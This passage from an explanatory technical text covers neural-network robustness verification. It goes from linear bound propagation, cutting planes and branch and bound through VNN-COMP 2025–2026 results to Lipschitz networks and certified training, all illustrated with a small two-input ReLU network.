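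Linear bounds are not always tighter than interval bounds. For a ReLU neuron with pre-activation a between l = −1 and u = 2, CROWN's lower line is a itself, which falls to −1, while the interval lower bound is 0 because a ReLU is never negative. A verifier can compute both lower bounds on the margin and keep the larger, which is also sound.

A closely related family of verifiers, including DeepZ, represents a layer's possible values as a zonotope, which is a centre point plus a sum of line segments and is therefore symmetric about its centre. The segments record which neurons vary together. For an unstable neuron, this means choosing a lower line parallel to the upper one. In the example, the lower line would be (x₁ − x₂)/2, and the bound on the margin would still be −0.25 because that bound depends only on the upper line.

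### One margin or two logits

The calculation above bounds the margin directly. Bounding each logit separately is too loose here, as it was for the first version of the network. On the box of radius 0.5, A's logit, h₁ − 0.75, is at least 0.25, and B's logit, h₂, is at most 1. Subtracting these limits gives a lower bound of −0.75 on the margin, the same as with intervals. Both limits are exact, so the looseness again comes from the subtraction, which pairs A's worst input with B's best.

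The remedy requires almost no extra computation. Zhang and colleagues note that replacing the last layer's weights with the row for the expected class minus the row for its rival makes the margin the network's only output. This can also tighten interval bounds. If the two logits are 3h and 2h for a neuron h between 0 and 10, subtracting the second logit's upper limit from the first's lower limit gives −20, while the combined margin is h, which is never negative. With ten classes there are nine such margins to bound, but the verifier computes the hidden layers' limits only once because they are the same for all nine.

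*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses the combined row in a protocol for two parties who don't want to share their data. One holds the network's weights and the other holds the input. They compute together on encoded numbers and reveal only the final margin bound. This took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on network size and connection speed.

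### Optimising the slopes

CROWN chooses each neuron's lower slope separately, using a fixed rule that minimises the area, but this does not always give the best final bound. For example, ReLU(t) − t/2 has a true minimum of 0 for t between −1 and 2. CROWN's rule gives the slope 1, so the lower bound is t − t/2 = t/2, which falls to −0.5. The slope 0 gives −t/2, which falls to −1. The slope ½ gives a bound of exactly 0, because the two terms cancel.

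In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treated the slopes as variables and searched for the values that give the highest lower bound. Researchers now call this method α-CROWN. The search uses gradients, as training does, but it adjusts the slopes and keeps the network's weights fixed. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time, even before it finds the best slopes.

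The alternative is to give all the triangles to a linear programming solver. If the limits l and u are fixed for every neuron, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But α-CROWN can also tighten the limits, because those in later layers depend on the slopes chosen in earlier ones. A linear program needs fixed limits, since treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, α-CROWN's bound starts well below the linear program's and soon exceeds it. They also report that α-CROWN can be 10 to 100 times as fast as solving the linear program.

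None of this improves the bound for the small network. Its only unstable neuron, h₂, has a negative coefficient, so the calculation uses the upper line. Because α affects only the lower line, every choice of slope gives −0.25. Better limits would not help either, because −1 and 1 are already the exact minimum and maximum of x₁ − x₂.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that on large networks, when α-CROWN runs together with splitting, the slopes take up more GPU memory than the network's weights. Distributing the weights over several GPUs therefore solves only part of the memory problem.

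### What a negative bound means

A negative bound leads only to the verdict "unknown", which is not evidence against the network. Between radius 0.417 and 0.625, the linear bound on the small network is negative although every input in the box gets the decision A. The size of a negative bound doesn't measure danger either. At radius 0.5, the interval bound is −0.75 and the linear bound is −0.25 for the same network and box, so the difference comes entirely from the method.

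The point where the linear bound is lowest may still be a counterexample, which a forward pass can check. At radius 0.7 this point is the corner (0.3, 0.3), the earlier counterexample, and the forward pass refutes the claim. At radius 0.5 it is (0.5, 0.5), where the true margin is 0.25, so the forward pass neither proves nor refutes the claim. The verifier can then split the region into smaller ones and bound each separately. α,β-CROWN does this when its linear bound is inconclusive, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

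Reported certified accuracies therefore depend on the verifier as well as on the network. If several verifiers are all sound, an input is certified when any one of them succeeds, so combining them can raise the figure. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example with a small MNIST network, for which at most 48% of the inputs could have been robust. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation, certified 22% of the inputs by itself. Running a less demanding verifier first on the same network, and passing only the undecided inputs to the semidefinite one, raised the figure to 36% and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72.

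### The limit of one neuron at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large class of methods cannot give a better bound than a particular linear program. This program keeps the whole triangle around every unstable neuron and uses the tightest limits l and u that such programs can provide. Interval bounds, zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly all work with looser versions of it. Methods that solve the dual problem, an equivalent formulation in which any trial solution gives a valid bound, cannot beat it either. Nor can α-CROWN, although it can beat a linear program that uses looser limits.

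Salman and colleagues called the limit the convex relaxation barrier and used more than 22 years of processor time to measure it. The optimal program requires solving two linear programs for every neuron, so they spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 machines. The following table converts their reported error rates to accuracies. The networks classify MNIST digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column is the accuracy that remains after removing every input for which an exact solver found a counterexample.

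| Training and radius | Certified by a fast linear method | Certified by the optimal linear program | Certified by the exact solver (one-hour limit) | Most that could be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ε = 0.03 | 24% | 34% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 29% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
| For certification, ε = 0.1 | 82% | 83% | 86% | 86% |

On the first two networks, the optimal program certifies about ten percentage points more than the fast method, and the exact solver certifies at least 17 points more than the optimal program. The claims that only the exact solver certifies are true, but no method in the class can prove them, whichever lines it chooses. The barrier hardly matters on the third network, because training with a fast linear bound made such bounds tight on it.

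They also compared certified radii with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all the networks. The true safe radius lies between the two, so attacks that missed closer counterexamples may account for some of the gap.

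For the small network, the optimal linear program gives −0.25, the same bound as CROWN, so CROWN is already at the barrier. The triangle around h₂ depends only on x₁ − x₂, and when that difference is 0, it allows h₂ to be anything from 0 to 0.5. The program sets h₂ to 0.5 at the corner (0.5, 0.5), where its true value is 0, and this accounts for the whole error.

### Cuts and constraints on several neurons

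To do better, a verifier has to use information that the triangle leaves out. In the example, x₂ is at least 0.5, so x₁ − x₂ is at most x₁ − 0.5. And x₁ is at least 0.5, so x₁ − 0.5 is never negative. Together these facts give

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ − 0.5.

Replacing the old upper line with this one gives m(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − 0.5) − 0.75 = x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.25. The bound is now exact and proves the claim. The same argument gives a lower bound of 1.25 − 2ε for every radius ε up to 1, so it certifies the full radius of 0.625.

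The new inequality still concerns a single neuron, but it depends on x₁ and x₂ separately, not only on their difference. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, worked out all the inequalities of this kind for a ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. Optimisation researchers call such additions cutting planes, or cuts, because they cut away part of the relaxed region without removing any true value. The example has one other cut, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1.5 − x₂. The triangle's upper line is the average of the two cuts, so at every point at least one of them is at least as tight as the line.

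A neuron with 100 inputs can have more than 10³⁰ cuts. Instead of listing them all, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues solve the relaxed problem first, then find the cut that its solution violates most. Finding this cut takes time proportional to the number of inputs. The choice matters because the example's other cut would give a bound of −0.75 if it replaced the upper line. The relaxed solution is the corner (0.5, 0.5) with h₂ = 0.5. The procedure picks the useful cut because it requires h₂ to be at most 0 at that corner, while the other cut only requires h₂ to be at most 1.

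They built two verifiers on this idea. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines and replaces upper lines with violated cuts, while OptC2V adds cuts to the full linear program in three rounds. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified on three of their seven networks. The last row gives the number of correctly classified images on which an attack found no counterexample.

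| Method | MNIST, six layers of 100 neurons, ε = 0.026 | MNIST, large convolutional network, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, small convolutional network, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 652 | 359 |
| Triangle linear program | 201 | 743 | 373 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 691 | 390 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly | 441 | 736 | 399 |
| No counterexample found | 842 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks and was faster on all seven. On the six-layer network, it took 8.7 seconds per image, compared with 50.5 for the linear program and 0.7 for DeepPoly. OptC2V took 137 seconds and certified more than twice as many images as the linear program, but it left about half of the 842 images undecided. The differences between methods were much smaller on the large convolutional network, the only one of the three trained with certification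 as a goal.

kPoly overcomes the barrier differently, by relating several neurons in the same layer to one another. In the small network, x₁ − x₂ equals (x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂ and x₂ is at least 0.5, so the argument of h₂ is at most h₁ − 1. Since h₁ is at least 1 in this box, h₁ − 1 is never negative, and therefore h₂ ≤ h₁ − 1. The margin h₁ − h₂ − 0.75 is then at least 0.25, which is again the exact answer. The hand proof for the first version of the network used the same kind of inequality.

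*Beta-CROWN* (2021) counts kPoly, OptC2V and the later multi-neuron method PRIMA among the strongest verifiers that do not split the problem. By contrast, CROWN and DeepPoly are fast, but running them longer does not improve their bounds. Semidefinite programming also captures interactions within a layer, though Salman and colleagues point out that it is not always tighter than the triangles, for instance when a layer has only one neuron. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. SDP-CROWN, a recent hybrid that Maleki and Adibi describe, adds constraints from semidefinite programming to linear bound propagation, which gives tighter bounds than CROWN and still scales to deep networks. Cuts can also come from splitting. BICCOS derives them from combinations of active and inactive neurons that the search has already ruled out, and uses them to tighten the bound on the original,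 unsplit problem.

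## Settling undecided cases by splitting

On the box of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), the linear bound on the small network's margin is −0.25, while the true minimum is 0.25. The whole error comes from h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the only unstable neuron. A verifier can remove it by treating the two signs of x₁ − x₂ separately:

- Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂. The margin is then (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.75 = 2x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.25 because x₂ is at least 0.5.
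- Where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, h₂ is 0. The margin is then x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.25.

Every point in the box belongs to at least one of these cases, so the claim is true. Neither case needs an approximation, because the network is linear once the sign is fixed.

### Branch and bound

Larger networks need many such splits, and the usual way to organise them is branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe it with a queue of unsolved problems:

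1. Put the original problem in the queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute a lower bound on its margin with a fast method such as CROWN.
3. If the bound is positive, the problem is proved, so discard it.
4. If not, choose an unstable neuron and add two problems to the queue, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, at which point the original claim is proved.

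The search also stops if it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Most verifiers run an attack first, since a successful attack makes the search unnecessary. Even after a timeout, the lowest bound among the problems left in the queue is a sound bound for the whole region.

This procedure is complete because no sequence of splits can be longer than the number of unstable neurons. When all of these neurons have a fixed sign, the network is linear and a linear program can find the exact minimum. If that minimum is zero or negative, the input where it occurs is a counterexample.

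The choice of which neuron to split affects only the running time, but the effect can be large. Verifiers therefore rank the neurons by an estimate of how much each split would raise the bound.

A verifier can also split the input region. In the example, cutting the box in half at x₂ = 1 gives linear bounds of 0.58 for the upper half and −0.08 for the lower. Cutting the lower half again at x₂ = 0.75 gives 0.05 and 0.35, so three boxes complete the proof. If the second cut is at x₁ = 1 instead, one of the new boxes has a bound of exactly zero and needs another cut.

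Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. For an image with 3,072 values, splitting every input range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### How many cases a proof can need

With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, and some claims force branch and bound through all of them. Take k copies of the small network, each with its own pair of inputs in the same box. Let the combined margin be 0.25 plus the sum, over all copies, of

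ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1.

With one copy, this is the original margin. Each copy contributes at least zero, so the true minimum is 0.25 for every k. But the linear bound drops by 0.5 for each copy whose second neuron is unsplit. After d splits it equals 0.25 − 0.5(k − d), which is positive only when d = k. Every branch must therefore split all k neurons, and the search ends with 2ᵏ cases, which is about a million for 20 copies and more than a billion for 30.

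The claim itself is easy to prove, because the copies are independent and each needs only two cases. The cut ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ − 0.5 proves it with no splits, which is why verifiers combine cuts with splitting.

Searches in practice are often much smaller than the worst case. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 problems for α,β-CROWN on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They also found that the bound stayed the same or rose in 96.6% to 99.9% of the steps from a problem to one of its parts. The bound can fall because α-CROWN chooses new slopes for each part, so the new approximation need not lie inside the old one.

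Ren and colleagues use this regularity to skip subproblems. Their method splits several neurons at once, then searches back along the same branch for the earliest point where the bound is positive. On 500 problems, it cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

### Carrying the splits into the bound

In the first example, the formula for each case was positive over the whole box, so it didn't matter which part of the box the case covered. It can matter, as it does for the earlier version of the network, which has margin h₁ − h₂ + 2.2 and whose region is the box of radius 1 around (1, 0). Both neurons are unstable there because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each range from −1 to 3.

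| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Margin | Lowest value over the whole box | Lowest value where the case applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x₂ + 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ + 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | −x₁ + x₂ + 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The third formula reaches −0.8 at the corner (2, −1). But x₁ + x₂ equals 1 there, so the corner doesn't belong to the third case. To prove this case, the verifier has to use the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

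A linear program can include the condition as a constraint, but solving one for every case is slow. Ordinary bound propagation is fast but cannot fully use such conditions. *Beta-CROWN* closes this gap with a multiplier β for each split neuron. For any β that is zero or positive, β(x₁ + x₂) is at most zero wherever the condition holds. Adding it to the margin therefore gives a valid lower bound:

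m(x) ≥ −x₁ + x₂ + 2.2 + β(x₁ + x₂) = (β − 1)x₁ + (β + 1)x₂ + 2.2.

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum over the box is easy to compute. It is β − 0.8 for β between 0 and 1, and 1.2 − β for larger values. The best choice, β = 1, gives 0.2, which is the exact minimum for this case.

In a deeper network, the verifier makes the same adjustment while substituting back through the layers. It adds β times the neuron's argument if the neuron is inactive, and subtracts it if the neuron is active. It then improves the β values together with the slopes α, and it can stop at any time, just as it can when improving the slopes alone.

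The calculation is still a series of matrix operations, so a GPU can bound many cases at once. *Beta-CROWN* reports that this search is up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs. A later addition to α,β-CROWN removes the parts of a case that are already proved and tightens the limits on the neurons in the rest. Kaulen and colleagues report that this can more than halve both the problem size and the running time when verifying the stability of a neural controller.

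### Mixed-integer and SMT solvers

Verifiers can also give the splitting to a general-purpose method. Mixed-integer programming allows some variables in an otherwise linear problem to take only whole-number values. For an unstable neuron with argument a between l and u, output h, and a variable z that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ uz,  h ≤ a − l(1 − z).

The constraints force h to equal a if z is 1 and to be 0 if z is 0, so the encoding is exact. If the solver lets z take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle from the linear relaxation. The solver starts from that relaxation and runs its own branch and bound on the z variables.

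The search has to solve a linear program at each step, with variables for all the neurons involved. The resulting bounds can be tighter than those from one pass of CROWN, but each takes longer to compute, and linear programs don't parallelise on a GPU nearly as well as bound propagation. The search also depends on tight values of l and u, because loose ones enlarge the triangle and make more neurons look unstable. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks, after α-CROWN has tightened l and u.

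SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search with a procedure for a specific kind of mathematics, such as linear arithmetic. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, was an early SMT solver for ReLU networks, and NeuralSAT is a current one that also learns from failed combinations. Suppose neurons h₁ and h₂ have inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and x₁ is positive throughout a region. The two inputs cannot both be negative, because their sum is 2x₁. After finding this contradiction, the solver can record the rule "h₁ is active or h₂ is active". With k neurons to decide, this rule excludes a quarter of the 2ᵏ combinations.

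Learning takes extra computation, since the solver must find the cause of each contradiction and keep checking a growing list of rules. It saves time overall when the same few neurons cause many contradictions.

Verifying the ACAS Xu properties takes much less time than it once did. Ladner and colleagues note that the original times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, and NeuralSAT settled 183. Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

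### The competition in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Each team chooses one of three cloud machines, two with a GPU and one with more processor cores instead. The time limits for all instances in a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. Every benchmark has the same weight in the final score, regardless of how many instances it contains. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time.

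The 2025 edition's regular track had 16 benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted to include. α,β-CROWN won by settling 2,575 of the 2,699 instances (95%), with 1,493 claims proved and 1,082 refuted. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437.

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN won again. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that finished ninth.

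| Tool | Settled | Proved | Refuted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but proved only 27% as many claims, so the more elaborate methods help mostly with proving true claims. Vibecheck, a newcomer, combines most of the techniques described here. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

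The winner's share of settled instances fell from 95% to 94%, but the 2026 track included more benchmarks and some of the new ones were harder, so the drop doesn't mean that verifiers got worse. On CIFAR100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, the winner's share rose from 64.5% to 80%. This comparison is also inexact, because the organisers draw new images each year.

### What makes an instance hard

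People often describe a verifier's reach by the number of parameters in the largest network it has handled. The 2026 results show why this is a poor measure:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
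| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

VGG16, a photograph classifier, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 instance. In some of these instances only a single pixel can change, so most neurons keep their sign and few need splitting. A single-pixel result is weak evidence about the same network when every pixel can change.

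A tiny network can also be hard to verify. The drone benchmark covers a large range of flight states rather than a small neighbourhood of one example, so splitting is essential. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the benchmark's claims, while PyRAT and another verifier, NNV, found only a few counterexamples.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so two neurons that may both be unstable can replace a linear step. The Relusplitter benchmark uses this kind of change to make more neurons unstable in networks from older benchmarks without altering their outputs. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the benchmark's instances in 2025 and all 120 instances of a smaller set in 2026.

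For a fixed network, a larger radius usually means more unstable neurons. At (3, 1), neither neuron of the small network can change sign within radius 1, so a single linear formula gives the exact margin there. At (1, 1), by contrast, h₂ is unstable at every radius. Comparisons between different networks can go the other way, as Ladner and colleagues show for CIFAR-10 classifiers that researchers trained to be certifiable at a given radius. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

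| Radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks for the larger radius had far fewer timeouts, probably because their training put more weight on keeping the bounds tight, which greatly reduced their ordinary accuracy. At the smaller radius, the wide network had the lower certified accuracy, but up to 14 percentage points of its result were undecided, so it may be the more robust of the two.

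### How filtering changes a solve rate

The share of instances that a tool settles depends heavily on which instances the benchmark's designers kept. For CIFAR100, they removed every image that plain CROWN could prove, and kept a small proportion with known counterexamples. SuperSimple therefore proved none of the 200 remaining claims, but it settled 149 of 150 instances on a malware benchmark.

Removing easy images from a benchmark makes its solve rate lower than the rate for the whole test set. Suppose CROWN proves 700 of 1,000 images robust and a stronger verifier settles 80% of the other 300. The benchmark's solve rate is then 80%, although the two methods together have settled 94% of the images.

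As a real example, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 verification tasks on the classifiers in the last table and two networks for another dataset. The designers then built a competition benchmark of 60 tasks from the same six networks. They chose 18 of the 60 from tasks that had timed out and another 18 from tasks that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes per task, α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the benchmark.

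A high solve rate doesn't mean the network is robust, because refuted claims also count as settled. On the 2026 CORA benchmark of small image classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 84% of the 180 instances, proving 25 claims and refuting 127.

Removing images with known counterexamples can let a tool answer "holds" every time with little risk of losing points, if nearly all the remaining claims are true or nobody can refute them. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark filtered it this way, and Ladner and colleagues caution that it may not expose unsound verifiers. A tool called ACT answered "holds" on all 200 of the benchmark's instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. We cannot tell from its transformer score whether its bounds were better or unsound, because the rules did not require a proof.

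## Training networks that can be certified

How much a verifier can prove about a network depends heavily on the network's training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same seven-layer architecture. The first had only adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. It classified 88.2% of the test images correctly without an attack and 73.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. But branch and bound, with up to ten minutes per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The second network was also trained for certification. Its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 81.6%, but the same verifier certified 64.4% of those 500 images.

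Training for accuracy alone prepares a network poorly for certification. It rewards a large margin at the training examples, however quickly the margin shrinks away from them. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin of an ordinary classifier, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and reaches zero at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. Training for accuracy also does nothing to keep the bounds tight, and their looseness multiplies from layer to layer.

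One remedy is to build the network so that its margin cannot fall quickly. The other is to put a computed bound into the training objective, so that training tightens the bound.

### A limit on how fast the margin can fall

A margin m has the Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Moving the input by at most ε therefore lowers the margin by at most Lε. If the margin at x is greater than Lε, it stays positive everywhere within ε of x, so the decision cannot change. The certified radius is the margin divided by L. Since L is the same for every input, certifying a decision takes only one forward pass.

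Designers often know a Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of logits rather than for each margin. Because one logit can rise while another falls, the difference between them can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector does in the ℓ2 norm. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2·L.

One can find L for a deep network by multiplying the constants of its layers. If f multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most K₁, and g does so by at most K₂, then applying f and then g multiplies it by at most K₁K₂. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this bound for any ℓp norm in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it multiplies the length of any vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

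The small network's first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Their squares add up to 2(x₁² + x₂²), so the layer lengthens every vector by a factor of exactly √2. The last step, h₁ − h₂, also has Lipschitz constant √2, and multiplying the two gives L = 2. At (1, 1) the margin is 1.25, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.25/2 = 0.625. This radius is exact because the boundary point (1, 0.375) lies at that distance.

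The largest ℓ∞ box that fits in a disc of radius 0.625 has radius 0.625/√2 ≈ 0.442, since the corners of any larger box stick out. Every box of radius below 0.625 is safe, but this certificate doesn't establish that because it covers only the disc.

Repeating the calculation in the ℓ∞ norm still gives a loose bound. Each of the two sums can change by up to 2ε, and bounding the layers separately allows their difference to change by up to 4ε. The product bound is therefore 4, while the true ℓ∞ constant is 2, and the certified box has a radius of 0.3125. Interval bounds gave the same radius for the same reason.

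### Why orthogonal layers help

The product bound can be far too high because a layer may shrink the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and have a true constant of 1. Ten such pairs in a row would give a bound of more than a million.

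Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, and it then preserves every ℓ2 distance:

‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so in a stack of such layers the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both 1 at any depth. The first layer of the small network is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so it stretches every direction by √2, including the one that matters most to the last step.

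ReLU can still shrink the distance between two inputs, because it sends all negative numbers to zero. Lipschitz networks often use functions that shrink distances less, such as the absolute value, or MinMax, which sorts numbers in pairs.

A low Lipschitz constant isn't enough by itself, because a network with a constant of 1 could still give all the classes nearly equal scores. Its certificates would then be correct but cover only tiny radii. Multiplying the logits by ten wouldn't increase those radii, since it would multiply L by ten as well. Training therefore has to encourage a large margin explicitly. A common method subtracts √2 Lε from the correct class's logit before computing the loss, which trains the network to score the correct class at least that much above the others. For the image on which ResNet-56 lost its margin within 0.07, Brau and colleagues show a 1-Lipschitz classifier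 with a certified radius of about 0.24.

The remaining difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal during training, since an ordinary training step adds a small matrix to W and the sum is rarely orthogonal. A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity keeps W only approximately orthogonal. Another approach computes W from unconstrained parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, but the formula has to run in every training step.

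### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies W by another orthogonal matrix at each training step. If A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, its matrix exponential I + A + A²/2 + … is orthogonal. In two dimensions this exponential is a rotation, so a training step turns the weights slightly without changing any lengths. Computing the full series is slow for large matrices, and the steps are small, so Hu and colleagues usually stop at the second, third or fourth power of A, depending on the step's size. The errors accumulate, so Hu and colleagues replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

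An image classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. Most do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block mixes the features with orthogonal matrices before and after shifting some of them by one position along the image's two axes. It then takes the absolute value of some of the features. In exact arithmetic, every step has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does the whole network.

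The design scales to two billion parameters. The table compares the design's results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with those of two earlier Lipschitz networks. Each cell shows ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
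| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so no single network has both 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. The improvement is large at radius 1, but at radius 36/255 LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than BRONet's. LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters, though BRONet used extra images.

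Both radii are small in terms of pixels. A radius of 36/255 lets one colour value change by 36 of its 255 brightness steps if nothing else changes. It lets every value in a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, with three colour values each, change by about two steps, or every value in a 224 × 224 image, the usual size for ImageNet, change by less than a tenth of a step. A radius of 1 lets a single value go from darkest to brightest, or every value in the patch change by about 15 steps. Spread over the whole image, it allows only about two thirds of a step per value, so brightening the photograph by a single step takes it outside both balls.

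### Putting the bound into the training objective

Lipschitz networks work best for ℓ2 regions. For ℓ∞ boxes, most researchers keep an ordinary ReLU network and change what it is trained to minimise. Ordinary training minimises a loss that falls as the margins rise. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's margin. Robust training minimises the worst-case loss, which is the largest value the loss takes in the region.

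Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, but it can be bracketed. An attack gives a number that is at most the worst-case loss, because the altered input is one point in the region. A sound lower bound on the margin, put into the formula, gives a number that is at least the worst-case loss. For the small network at (1, 1), with a box of radius 0.5:

| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Loss |
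|---|---|---|
| The example itself | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| The worst input, (0.5, 0.5), which an attack can find | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| The interval bound | −0.75 | 1.14 |

Ordinary training lowers the first loss, adversarial training the second, and certified training the third. The third loss can fall without any change in the true worst case if the network becomes easier to bound. Suppose training produces a network with the margin ReLU(2x₂) − 0.75. At (1, 1), its margin is still 1.25 and its safe radius is still 0.625. But its neurons no longer partly cancel each other, so the interval bound equals the true worst-case margin of 0.25, and the third loss drops from 1.14 to 0.58.

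The example also shows how certified training can reduce accuracy. The new network ignores x₁, so it can't represent the old decision boundary. At (0.1, 0.5), the old network outputs B and the new one outputs A, so if B is correct, tightening the bound has introduced an error.

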